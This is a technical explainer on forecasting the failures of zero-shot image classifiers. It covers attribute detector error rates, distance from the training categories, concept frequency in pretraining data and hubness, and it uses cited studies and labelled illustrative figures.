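Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, built detector error rates into a classifier made of decision trees. Each node compares one detector's output with a cut-off and sends the image left if the output is higher and right if not. For each unseen category, they trained 100 trees to separate it from the other unseen categories. They had no images of these categories, so they trained the trees on attribute lists, which they call signatures.

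If the detectors were perfect, the elephant's signature would always go left at a node that checks for "gray". If the detector fires on only 60% of gray images, Jayaraman and Grauman send 0.6 of the signature to the left and 0.4 to the right. Each fraction splits again at the next node, until parts of the signature have reached all the leaves. The fractions at the leaves estimate what share of a large set of real elephant photographs would end up at each one.

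During training, the method chooses the check at each node by its information gain, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the category:

$$\mathrm{IG}=H(p)-\left[w_L H(p_L)+w_R H(p_R)\right]$$

Here *p* is the elephant's share of all the signature fractions at the node, and $p_L$ and $p_R$ are its shares in the two branches. The weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ are the proportions of the total that go to each branch. *H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a share of one half and 0 for a share of 0 or 1.

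The table shows the fraction of each signature that goes left for three versions of the "gray" detector. All the rates except the 60% are invented.

| | Perfect detector | TPR 0.6, FPR 0.1 | TPR 0.6, FPR 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant (gray) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rhinoceros (gray) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Zebra (not gray) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Tiger (not gray) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Elephant's share of left branch | 50% | 43% | 25% |
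| Elephant's share of right branch | 0% | 15% | 25% |
| Information gain | 0.31 bits | 0.06 bits | 0 bits |

When a detector's TPR equals its FPR, all gaps are zero and the same fraction of each category goes left. Both branches then contain the same mix of categories as before the split, so the detector's answer carries no information about the category. A tree therefore gains nothing by splitting on such a detector, even if the attribute itself separates the categories well.

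The method recalculates the rates at each node using only the test images that reached it. If all the images at a node have already scored above 0.7 for "gray", they will all pass a second check at 0.5, so both rates there are 1. Recalculating the rates also accounts for some of the correlation between detectors' errors, which the simple product in the okapi forecast leaves out.

The attribute lists can be unreliable too. A person has hands, but many photographs of people do not show them. To allow for this, Jayaraman and Grauman added copies of the lists with some yes entries changed to no. The best proportion to change was 15% for animals and 30% for a collection of animals, vehicles and household objects. For scenes it was zero, probably because an attribute such as "climbing" applies to nearly any picture of a mountain.

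### What the error rates added, and what was missing

Jayaraman and Grauman tested the method on 10 unseen categories from Lampert and colleagues' animal dataset (AwA), 12 from aPascal-aYahoo (aPY) and 10 from the scene dataset SUN. The table gives the accuracy on each dataset in percent.

| Method | AwA | aPY | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 40.5 | 18.1 | 52.5 |
| Trees that assume perfect detectors | 36.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
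| Trees with error rates from seen categories | 43.0 | 26.0 | 56.2 |
| Trees with error rates from the unseen categories | 54.2 | 33.5 | 66.7 |

On scenes, decision trees that assumed perfect attribute detectors barely beat the 10% accuracy of guessing. Using the detectors' error rates on seen categories raised accuracy to 56.2%, so these rates must partly predict how the detectors behave on new categories. The rates helped most where the detectors were weak. With animal detectors trained on only 500 images, the trees' lead over direct attribute prediction grew from 2.5 points to about 8.

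The researchers could compute the last row of the table only because they had labels for the test images. The detectors and attribute lists were the same as in the row above, and only the source of the error rates differed. The two rows differed by between 7.5 and 11.2 points, but would have been about equal if the rates had carried over unchanged, so the detectors made different errors on the new categories. A forecast based on error rates from the seen categories would have missed those differences.

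The gap probably overstates the gain from knowing the right rates, because the trees in the last row were fitted to the same images used to test them. The detectors also relied on 2014 image features such as colour histograms, so the gap may be a different size today. Jayaraman and Grauman tested whether error rates improve a classifier, but not how well the rates predict which categories it will get wrong.

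Jayaraman and Grauman report a negligible effect from measuring the error rates mainly on the seen categories most similar to the unseen ones, which for okapis might be zebras and giraffes. They concentrated the validation data on seen categories with similar attribute lists, but two animals can have similar lists even if their shared attributes look different, which may explain the result. Using fewer categories also leaves fewer images from which to estimate each rate.

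### Detectors that learn the wrong attribute

A detector's errors can differ on unseen categories partly because it can rely on attributes that usually accompany its own, as when a stripe detector relies on contrast. Jayaraman and Grauman's example is learning "furry" and "brown" from pictures of furry brown bears. The mistake appears only when a new animal is furry but not brown.

In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds in 50 categories. Each category is a unique combination of five parts, and each part comes in several versions. The researchers withheld ten categories from training at a time, but every version of every part on the withheld birds also appeared in training, so only the combinations were new.

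A network that read all the parts from the whole picture was 94% to 99% accurate per part on seen categories. On the hidden categories, its accuracy was 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. When Ngo and colleagues instead gave separate networks a masked crop of one part each, accuracy on the hidden categories stayed at 98% or above. Testing both designs only on seen birds would not have revealed this difference.

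The whole-picture network often predicted the version of a part that had usually appeared with another part in training. Covering the other part reduced how often this happened by 5.5 percentage points on average, but made almost no difference for the networks that were given crops. This tendency does not fully explain why whole-picture networks were less reliable. Separate whole-picture networks for each part showed little of it and were still much less reliable than the networks given crops, and Ngo and colleagues have not established why.

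Such errors make a new bird look like a familiar one, so they lower accuracy more when the classifier can also choose familiar categories. The whole-picture network was right 68% of the time when choosing among only the ten hidden categories, but 9% of the time when choosing among all 50. The crop readers' accuracy fell less, from 81% to 68%.

Crops helped much less on photographs of real traffic signs. The models answered only when the parts they had read fitted exactly one sign. For new combinations, 99.8% of the whole-picture model's answers were wrong, compared with 67% for the crop readers. Most of the remaining errors came from misread pictograms.

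*SUB* (2025) found a similar problem with bird attributes, using generated pictures of known species with one attribute replaced. The tested models were up to 96.7% accurate on attributes in ordinary bird photographs, but none recognised the replacement attribute more than 45.7% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Human annotators recognised it 94% of the time, so the attribute was plainly visible.

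### Attributes that change their appearance

A detector can also learn the right attribute but only in some of its forms. Zebras and pigs both have tails, for example, but their tails look different. Jayaraman and Grauman give the similar example of a bumpy road and a bumpy rash.

Gan, Yang and Gong (2016), in *Learning Attributes Equals Multi-Source Domain Generalization*, treated each category as a separate source of data and learned image features that differ less between categories. On the ten unseen animals, the detectors' average AUC for telling whether an image showed an attribute rose from 78.9% to 84.4%. The method helped considerably with attributes such as "muscle" and "domestic", which occur in animals that look very different. It did little for "swim", which visually similar animals share, or for "yellow", whose detector was already almost perfect. A forecaster therefore has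 most reason to distrust detectors for attributes that cover a wide range of appearances.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, show that a detector can fail even when the image features contain the information it needs. They drew robots with ten foot designs, some pointy and some flat, and trained a network on six of the designs. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal features to tell pointy feet from flat ones. Its accuracy on the other four designs ranged from 30% to 90% when they fitted it on the original six, but was 99% when they fitted it on those four.

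An accuracy of 30% is worse than tossing a coin. Reversing the answers would make them useful, but a user without labels can't know to do this. TPR − FPR becomes negative in the gap formula, and a rule that relies on that detector can be wrong more than half the time.

General VLMs can serve as attribute detectors without training, since one can ask them whether an object has an attribute. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) tested such yes-or-no questions on photographs with labelled attributes. It also asked the same questions with an empty image to measure what the model associates with the object's name. The strength of this association predicted false positive rates for colours but not for materials, and the visual signal explained individual false positives better. The empty-image test needs no labels and may expose some unreliable colour attributes, but it cannot replace measuring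 false positive rates on labelled photographs.

### Checking whether the rates are stable

Jayaraman and Grauman measured their rates on a random 20% of the labelled images, so most of those images probably showed kinds of animal that the detectors had trained on. A better check is the rehearsal described earlier, which hides one group of similar categories at a time and retrains the detectors on the rest. The user keeps the cut-off fixed, measures each detector's TPR and FPR on the hidden group, and records how much the rates vary between groups.

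Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Splits Are Equal*, tested how much the grouping matters. They fitted detectors for 211 attributes on features from several pretrained models, using 1,854 kinds of object. Their score, given in points in the table, is a detector's F1 minus the F1 expected from guessing.

| Features | Random split | Split by clusters | Split by broad class |
|---|---|---|---|
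| SigLIP | 45.0 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| CLIP | 43.6 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| Swin-V2 | 43.2 | 34.3 | 25.1 |
| DINOv3 | 40.0 | 34.3 | 27.1 |

A standard algorithm produced the clusters from image features, so this split needs no expert knowledge. The strictest split keeps each broad class, such as containers, entirely on one side. Some of the decline under this strictest split may come from poorer training data, because a few attributes occur in only one broad class. Even so, a user whose unseen categories are unlike the labelled ones should not rely on rates from a random split.

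The variation in a detector's error rates matters as much as their average. The next table uses invented figures to compare two detectors for the attribute "black-and-white", both with an average TPR of 0.8 and an average FPR of 0.2. The bound is the worst-case error for zebra and okapi if the detector has the same rates on them as on that hidden group.

| Hidden group | Steady: TPR, FPR | Steady: bound | Erratic: TPR, FPR | Erratic: bound |
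|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and relatives | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.292 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.214 |
| Antelopes | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.305 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.240 |
| Cats | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.305 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.331 |
| Bears | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.318 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.435 |

An error rate of 0.305 is a reasonable forecast for the steady detector. The erratic detector has the same average, but its error rates range from 0.214 to 0.435, so the user should report the range. Small samples can make a steady detector look erratic, as with accuracies in the rehearsal.

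Averaging over attributes can lose even more information. Gan and colleagues compared two versions of their method on the unseen animals. One version's detectors had an average AUC only 0.5 points higher than the other's (84.4% against 83.9%), but its zero-shot accuracy was 10.2 points higher (73.8% against 63.6%). Average AUC would have been almost useless for predicting that difference in accuracy.

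Skirzyński and colleagues traced a similar discrepancy to a single attribute. They had a simulated expert and a language model correct a classifier's readings of robot parts, and each was right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the reading that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the improvements swapped too.

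A user with 85 attributes and limited time is therefore better off starting with the attributes that separate the pairs most likely to be confused. For zebra and okapi, that attribute is "black-and-white". An unstable "hooves" detector would not affect their bound, because both animals have hooves.

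## Distance from the training categories and frequency in pretraining data

In tests by Fircă and colleagues, attribute detectors did worse on a hidden broad class than on a random selection of hidden objects. Whole classifiers would probably show the same pattern, so a model trained on zebras and horses should do better on donkeys than on jellyfish. If this is right, the distance between an unseen category and the seen ones is a signal of likely failure that a user can compute from metadata alone.

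### Measuring the distance

In a hierarchy such as WordNet, the distance between two categories is the number of steps on the shortest path between them. If a hierarchy lists okapi and giraffe directly under "ruminant", they are two steps apart, one up and one down. Okapi and zebra are six steps apart if the path runs up through ruminants and even-toed animals to hoofed animals, then down through odd-toed animals and equines to zebra.

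For attribute lists or text vectors, distance is usually measured as cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. In the three-attribute matrix used earlier, okapi is 0.08 from zebra and 0.34 from tapir. The okapi is closer to the giraffe than to the zebra in the hierarchy, but it may be closer to the zebra in a matrix that has a column for stripes and none for neck length.

A user also has to combine many distances into one number. Using the distance to the nearest seen category assumes one close relative is enough. The average over all seen categories depends on which other categories have labels. If the labelled animals are a giraffe (two steps from okapi), a zebra and a horse (six each) and a tiger (seven), the average is 5.25. Labelling four more cats at seven steps raises it to 6.1, even though the giraffe photographs are still available.

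Some classifiers use distances directly. Changpinyo, Chao and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesized Classifiers for Zero-Shot Learning*, build the classifier for a new category as a weighted mix of base classifiers. In their standard setting there is one base classifier for each seen category, and its weight in the mix for category *c* is

$$s_{cr}=\frac{\exp(-d(a_c,b_r))}{\sum_{r'}\exp(-d(a_c,b_{r'}))}$$

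Here $a_c$ is the new category's attribute or word vector, $b_r$ is the vector of base classifier *r*, and *d* is a scaled squared distance. Three base classifiers at distances 1, 2 and 5 get weights of 72%, 27% and 1%. As with CLIP's softmax, the weights depend only on the differences between distances, so distances of 5, 6 and 9 give the same weights. A very remote category can therefore have the same mix as a close one, and a user who wants a warning has to check the distances rather than the weights.

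### Average accuracy falls with distance

Changpinyo and colleagues trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories and tested on 20,345 others, each represented by a word vector learned from Wikipedia. One version of their method labelled 10.5% of images correctly on the 1,509 categories within two steps of a training category in the ImageNet hierarchy, 2.9% on the 7,678 within three steps, and 1.4% on all 20,345. As in the similar tests by Xian and colleagues, the number of candidate names grows with distance, so these figures don't separate the effect of distance from the effect of having more names to choose from.

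Changpinyo and colleagues therefore also ran a test in which the classifier always chose among all 20,345 names, so the length of the list could not explain differences in accuracy. They measured accuracy separately for three non-overlapping groups: the 1,509 categories within two steps, the 6,169 at three steps, and the remaining 12,667. Accuracy still fell from each group to the next, both for their method and for an older one. They concluded that it is unrealistic to expect good results on categories too unlike the seen ones.

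An experiment on birds also suggests that accuracy falls with distance from the training categories. Accuracy on 50 unseen species was 38.4% after training on 50 seen species, 49.9% after 100 and 53.8% after 150. With more seen species, each unseen species is more likely to have a close relative in the training set. But adding species also adds training images, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of distance.

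### Almost no correlation for single categories

Le Cacheux, Popescu and Le Borgne (2020), in *Webly Supervised Semantic Embeddings for Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning*, expected to find the same pattern category by category. They used the same 1,000 training categories but only 500 unseen ones. Their classifier used a linear map from word vectors to image features, and the word vectors came from the titles and tags of Flickr photographs. It labelled 17.2% of images correctly.

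The number of WordNet steps from an unseen category to the nearest seen one had a correlation of -0.02 with accuracy on the unseen category. With 500 categories, chance alone can shift a correlation by 0.09 in either direction, so this result is indistinguishable from zero.

The two studies differ in several ways that matter here:

| | Changpinyo and colleagues | Le Cacheux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
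| Unseen categories to choose from | 20,345 | 500 |
| Source of word vectors | Wikipedia | Flickr titles and tags |
| Accuracy over all unseen categories | 1.4% | 17.2% |
| What they compared with distance | Averages of three groups | Accuracy of each category |

### How both results can hold

Averages over thousands of categories can reveal a difference that is barely visible in individual categories. Suppose three equally large groups, at increasing distance from the training categories, have average accuracies of 20%, 17% and 14%, and accuracy within each group has a standard deviation of 20 points. With a thousand categories per group, each average is accurate to within about a point, so the decline is clear. Yet across individual categories, the correlation between distance and accuracy is only -0.12.

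Averaging can't be the whole explanation. With the same spread, a correlation of -0.02 corresponds to a decline of about one point from the nearest group to the farthest, so if the relation is roughly linear, the group averages in the 500-category test would hardly have differed either. Something else must have made distance matter more in the larger test.

One possible explanation is crowding. Among 20,345 unseen categories, one that is far from every seen category probably has many closely related unseen categories, and the classifier can confuse it with any of them. A list of 500 leaves out most of these related categories. All three groups in the larger test had the same list, but some groups may have had more closely related categories on it than others.

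The far groups may also contain more rare and specialised categories. Xian and colleagues found much lower accuracy on the ImageNet categories with the fewest images, and rare names may also get poor word vectors. The choice of test categories is another possible cause. Le Cacheux and colleagues chose their 500 test categories because earlier work had found a structural bias in the usual ImageNet test that let a trivial model beat most zero-shot methods. Changpinyo and colleagues used the usual test, so this bias may explain some of the higher accuracy on their near categories. Neither study measured how much each difference contributes.

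The word vectors also affect accuracy on individual categories in a way that distance in a hierarchy cannot capture. Le Cacheux and colleagues replaced vectors learned from Wikipedia with their Flickr vectors, which left every category's distance from the seen ones unchanged. Accuracy rose on 265 of the 500 categories, by 13 points on average and by up to 88. It fell on 136, by 8 points on average and by up to 40, and stayed the same on 99.

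### Counting the unseen categories that are closer

In the same study, wrong predictions tended to land near the correct category in the hierarchy. That suggests counting the nearby categories that could attract them. Le Cacheux and colleagues tried two such counts:

| Measured in WordNet for each unseen category | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steps to the nearest seen category | -0.02 |
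| Unseen categories with the same parent | -0.16 |
| Unseen categories closer than the nearest seen one | -0.22 |

The last one is the number of unseen categories that are fewer steps from the target category than the nearest seen category is. Suppose the viceroy is unlabelled and the nearest labelled butterfly is four steps from it. Three other unlabelled species of its genus (the red-spotted purple, Lorquin's admiral and Weidemeyer's admiral) are two steps away, so the count is three. If the user labels some red-spotted purples, the nearest seen category is then two steps away, as close as the other two species, and the count drops to zero.

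The extremes fit the idea well. The classifier correctly labelled 63% of morels, which are close to a seen category, the agarics, and have no unseen siblings. Its accuracy was 1% on holly, 0% on teak and 3% on grevillea, which have many unseen siblings and no close seen relative. No woody plant was among the training categories, and the average accuracy over all woody plants was 5.3%.

Between these extremes, the count predicts accuracy poorly. A correlation of -0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between categories. In the earlier example of forecasting accuracy on okapis from ten held-out animals, using the count would narrow the range from ±0.41 to ±0.40. The count is more useful for spotting a whole branch of the hierarchy without labels, such as the woody plants, than for ranking the categories on a list.

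It also comes from a test in which the classifier could choose only unseen names. If the list also includes seen names, a nearby seen category still provides training images, but the classifier can also choose it by mistake. For example, a classifier trained on horses may label donkeys as horses, and a prediction based on the count would then overestimate its accuracy on donkeys.

### Pretraining data take the place of seen categories

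A vision-language model has no list of training categories, so the closest counterpart to distance is how often a concept occurs in the pretraining data. For example, a model might be trained on a million captioned images of tigers but only fifty of night snakes.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* counts 4,029 concepts, drawn from 27 test datasets, in collections of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. The method has three stages:

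1. Reduce the words in every caption to their base forms and index them. A concept of several words counts as present if all its words occur in the caption.
2. Run an image tagger, RAM++, on the images, using a description of each concept that GPT-4 wrote. Accept a tag only if the tagger gives it a probability of at least 0.7.
3. Count the pairs in which both the caption and the image contain the concept.

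The first stage alone would count a caption about an admiral in a red coat as an example of the red admiral butterfly. The image check removes most such cases, but its high threshold also misses real examples. Captions often don't match their images. In YFCC-15M, a collection from Flickr, the image and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs, compared with 5% in LAION-400M, a much larger web collection.

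### The log-linear relation

Across all the models in the study, average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For a concept that occurs *f* times,

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

where *b* is the gain from ten times as many examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent for four CLIP-type models, with concepts grouped by count.

| Model, pretraining data | None found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
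|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CC-3M | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| ViT-B/16, CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Between the second and last columns of figures, accuracy is about 10 points higher for each tenfold increase in examples for the two smaller collections (3 and 12 million pairs), and about 6 points higher for LAION-400M. At 6 points per tenfold increase, gaining 20 points takes roughly 2,000 times as many examples.

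A model may have trained on a concept even if its count is zero. Two of the LAION-400M models performed slightly better on concepts with no matches than on those with one to ten. The counting method probably missed many images of the concepts with no matches, and the models may also have learned something from related concepts. The main analysis leaves out zero counts because they are unreliable.

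Near-copies of the test images in web data don't seem to be the only reason that common concepts do well. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* tests a model trained on a collection of 200 million images after the 50 million most similar to the test sets were removed. Accuracy dropped, but it still rose with the logarithm of the concept's count in the pretraining data. This trend also held for models trained entirely on generated images and captions. Frequency could still stand in for other kinds of difficulty, because many of the rarest concepts are bird species or aircraft models, which have similar-looking neighbours whatever their frequency.

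### Scatter around the line

These are averages over groups of concepts, like the three ImageNet groups. The study plots average accuracy within frequency bins, drops bins with very few concepts, and reports correlations for the resulting lines. Such a correlation can be close to 1 even when the correlation across single categories is weak. Suppose accuracy rises by 6 points for each tenfold increase in count, counts have a standard deviation of one factor of ten, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 points around the line. The correlation across single categories is then only 0.23.

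Accuracy varies most among the most frequent concepts. Very frequent words such as "watch", "bear", "fly" and "bridge" often have several meanings. Others are broad. "Dog" covers many breeds, so accuracy on it depends on which dogs are in the test. For the models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M, average accuracy even dipped for the most frequent concepts.

Anyone using counts as a signal should therefore test them on seen categories first. Taking the logarithm does not change the rank correlation, but it matters when converting counts into forecast percentages. Adding one to each count first avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

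### One concept under several names

Counting only one name for a concept can badly underestimate how common the concept is in pretraining captions. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for common ways of referring to each concept and searched the captions for all of them, such as "Panthera tigris" as well as "tiger". They then used Llama 2 to compare each matching caption with a definition of the concept and reject irrelevant ones, such as captions about tiger sharks or Tiger Woods. They adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the accepted captions in a small hand-checked sample were correct.

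This method needs only the captions, which are about 60 gigabytes for LAION-400M, compared with about 10 terabytes for the whole collection. However, it misses anything that is in the picture but not in the caption. Nobody can say exactly how many occurrences it misses, because the collection has no true labels.

Parashar and colleagues compared the rarest 20% of categories in each dataset with the other 80%. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of OpenCLIP models trained on two sizes of the LAION collection.

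| Pretraining data | ImageNet, common | ImageNet, rare | Nine datasets, common | Nine datasets, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 64.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 52.5 |
| LAION-2B | 68.0 | 61.0 | 68.6 | 58.4 |

The gap on ImageNet shrank from 9.6 to 7.0 points with the larger collection. An accuracy of 61% is still respectable, so being in the rarest fifth is weak evidence that the classifier will fail on a category. But CLIP scored below 10% on more than ten ImageNet categories, including the night snake.

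Counting each synonym separately, as well as all of them together, helps distinguish a rare concept from a poorly chosen name. "ATM" is about ten times as common in LAION as "cash machine", so a user who counted only "cash machine" would underestimate how common the concept is. Parashar and colleagues replaced every category name with its most frequent synonym, which raised average accuracy on eight datasets from 62.6% to 66.0%. Accuracy on flowers rose from 68.0% to 76.6%, but on ImageNet, where people had already spent a year refining the names, it rose only from 62.9% to 63.6%.

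The most frequent synonym can be too broad. For example, ChatGPT suggested "big cat" for tiger, a name CLIP could confuse with ImageNet's tabby cat. The method therefore keeps a synonym only if its text vector is closer to that of the original name than to that of any other category's name. If every acceptable name for a category is rare, renaming won't help, and the low count suggests the classifier may fail on that category.

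### When the pretraining data are secret

Many model developers do not publish their training data, but a user can count concepts in a public web collection instead, because concept counts are similar across such collections. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept counts in four collections. The lowest, 0.63 to 0.76, were between LAION-400M and the other three. These figures cover common and rare concepts together, so they do not show how well the counts of rare concepts agree, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

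Tests on closed-data models give more direct support. Parashar and colleagues found a similar decline in accuracy on ImageNet categories that are rarer in LAION, both for OpenAI's CLIP and for MetaCLIP, which used other data. MetaCLIP's developers had tried to balance their data by capping each of 500,000 search phrases at 20,000 images. More than half of the phrases still had fewer than 50 images, probably because the web has few pictures of things like tailed frogs and poke bonnets.

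*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* also introduces "Let It Wag!", a test set of 290 concepts that are rare in LAION-400M. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on the rare concepts. The largest model trained on WebLI, another private collection, scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 67.3% on the rare concepts. The rare set should be easier because it has fewer names to choose from, but many of those names belong to closely related species and aircraft.

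Public counts are misleading if the developer trained the model on a specialised collection that it bought or made. A model trained on a museum's butterfly archive may recognise species that hardly appear on the web. If the user has labels for a few such species and the model does well on them, public counts are probably a poor guide to its performance on the unlabelled ones.

### Combinations of concepts and newer models

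How common a category is on its own may matter less if it appears in unusual company, such as a zebra in a living room. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tests this with generated images that pair an ImageNet object with another object. It measures how familiar a pair is by pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

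Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two concepts occur together than they would by chance. If each occurs in 1% of captions and both occur together in 0.1%, they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict. CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with PMI, with an accuracy gap of 18%, and larger models helped only slightly. Each image is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so a correlation that high almost certainly describes averages over many images.

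*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that how often each object appears in the pretraining data is enough to predict how well CLIP handles combinations of them, across model sizes and amounts of training data. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) divides out those individual frequencies, so the two studies measure different things, and both measures could matter. A user with camera-trap pictures could first count how often "okapi" appears in the pretraining data, then check how often it occurs with words such as "night" or "infrared".

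Both follow-ups support the link between frequency and accuracy, but they too are about CLIP. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on rare concepts seems to be narrowing in stronger models of that type. Among the high-capacity models tested on "Let It Wag!", each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. There is less evidence for general models. GPT-4V and LLaVA, two earlier chatbots that accept images, both failed to recognise the night snake when Parashar and colleagues tried them. It is not yet known whether web frequency still predicts which categories the general models of 2026 get wrong. A user with labelled categories can test this on a particular model by checking whether its accuracy tends to be lower on categories with lower LAION counts.

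## Categories that attract wrong predictions

Caption counts suggest which categories a model recognizes poorly, but not which categories it mistakes them for. Wrong predictions tend to collect in hubs, which are prototypes that are nearest to far too many inputs, and in seen categories, if these are candidates alongside the unseen ones. A user can measure both tendencies without labels for any unseen category.

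### Counting how often a prototype comes nearest

For a prototype *c*, the count $N_k(c)$ is the number of inputs that have *c* among their *k* nearest prototypes. With *k* = 1, it is simply the number of inputs that the classifier assigns to *c*. The usual measure of hubness is the skewness of these counts over all *C* prototypes,

$$S=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\left(\frac{N_k(c)-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3$$

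where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Skewness is zero when the counts spread evenly around their mean, and positive when a few lie far above the rest.

Skewness can mislead when there are few prototypes. If one of ten prototypes gets 420 of 1,000 inputs and the other nine share the rest equally, the skewness of the counts is 2.67, the highest value possible with ten prototypes. It is also 2.67 if one gets 110 and the others get about 99 each, which is harmless. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all counts are equal and close to 1 when one of many prototypes gets every input. It separates the two cases, at 0.32 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

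### Why hubs arise

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) drew 10,000 random points and counted how many other points had each one among their five nearest neighbours. When the coordinates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the skewness of these counts was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. When the coordinates came from a bell curve, it was 19.2 in 100 dimensions.

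The hubs were the points nearest the centre of the data. In 100 dimensions, points drawn from a bell curve lie about 10 units from the centre, give or take 0.7. A point 8.6 units from the centre is typically 13.2 units from any other point, while an ordinary one is 14.1 away. Since nearly all distances are around 14, being slightly closer puts the central point on many nearest-neighbour lists. In three dimensions, most points have neighbours so close that distance from the centre hardly matters. For the evenly spread points, the rank correlation between the number of lists a point appeared on and its distance from the centre was -0.02 in three dimensions and -0.87 in 100.

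Real data show the same pattern less strongly. Across 50 datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.62 between skewness and the number of dimensions. The correlation between skewness and intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the data actually vary in, was 0.80.

### Why regression makes them worse

Many older zero-shot classifiers use regression to map an input into the space of category vectors, then choose the nearest category. Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, tested this method on translation, where each Italian word is a category. They fitted a linear map from English to Italian word vectors on 5,000 word pairs and applied it to 1,500 new English words, with 200,000 Italian words as candidates. When they searched from the true Italian vectors, no candidate was among the 20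 nearest for more than 11 test words. When they searched from the mapped vectors, the worst hub, meaning the candidate that appeared most often, was among the 20 nearest for at least 40.

Many of the hubs were junk, such as the date "11/09/2002". Hubs clearly caused some of the errors, because a correction that demotes them raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.7%. The correction needs unlabelled inputs, which in this case were the test words and 20,000 other English words.

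*Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (Shigeto et al., 2015) explains why mapping inputs by regression creates hubs. Regression predicts values that vary less than the real ones, so mapped inputs crowd towards the centre. Suppose two prototypes lie on a line at -1 and 3, so the boundary between them is at 1. If the mapping shrinks input values to 30% of what they should be, inputs that belong at -1 land at -0.3 and inputs that belong at 3 land at 0.9. Both groups are now nearer to the first prototype, so the classifier assigns them all to it.

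Their remedy is to map the category vectors into the space of inputs instead. The prototypes then shrink to -0.3 and 0.9, the boundary moves to 0.3, and inputs at -1 and 3 get the right labels. On Lampert and colleagues' animal photographs, with 40 seen and ten unseen kinds, reversing the map cut the skewness of $N_1$ from 2.61 to 0.08 and raised accuracy from 22.6% to 41.3%. A skewness of 2.61 is almost the maximum for ten categories, so before the reversal one animal's $N_1$ was well above those of the other nine.

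A classifier that regresses from inputs to category vectors therefore deserves more suspicion, on its design alone, than one that regresses from category vectors to inputs. The kind of input may matter too. *Mitigating the Hubness Problem for Zero-Shot Learning of 3D Objects* (2019) reports worse hubness for three-dimensional scans than for ordinary images.

### Looking for hubs with seen-category inputs

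The studies above counted hubs on the test inputs, which a user in the strict case does not have. The user can instead classify inputs from seen categories, allowing the classifier to choose only among the unseen prototypes. Every prediction will be wrong, but counting how often each prototype is chosen can still help identify hubs.

Suppose the wildlife project runs 1,000 photographs of 20 labelled animals against ten unseen prototypes. An even spread would give each prototype 100, but "okapi" draws 420. It may be a hub. It may also just resemble the labelled animals more than the other nine do, in which case a horse photograph goes to "okapi" because "walrus" and "bat" are worse. Sorting the 420 by their true category helps to tell these apart, as in this table of invented figures:

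| Photographs of | Number | Labelled "okapi" if it is only similar | Labelled "okapi" if it is a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoofed animals | 400 | 370 | 170 |
| Cats and bears | 300 | 35 | 125 |
| Whales and seals | 300 | 15 | 125 |

If a category's prototype wrongly attracts two-fifths of whale images, it will probably attract walrus images too. A prototype that wrongly attracts only hoofed animals could cause errors mainly on other hoofed animals among the unseen categories.

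Held-out categories give a stronger check. The project hides ten labelled animals, retrains, and counts how many photographs of the remaining animals the classifier assigns to each of the ten hidden prototypes. It then uses the hidden labels to count how many photographs of the other nine hidden animals the classifier wrongly assigns to each prototype. The project should treat the 420 as a warning only if the two counts rank the prototypes similarly over several splits.

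It also helps to test photographs of the hidden animals against the real unseen prototypes. Photographs of the seen animals may understate how far new animals drift towards a hub, because the classifier was fitted to the seen animals and maps them unusually well.

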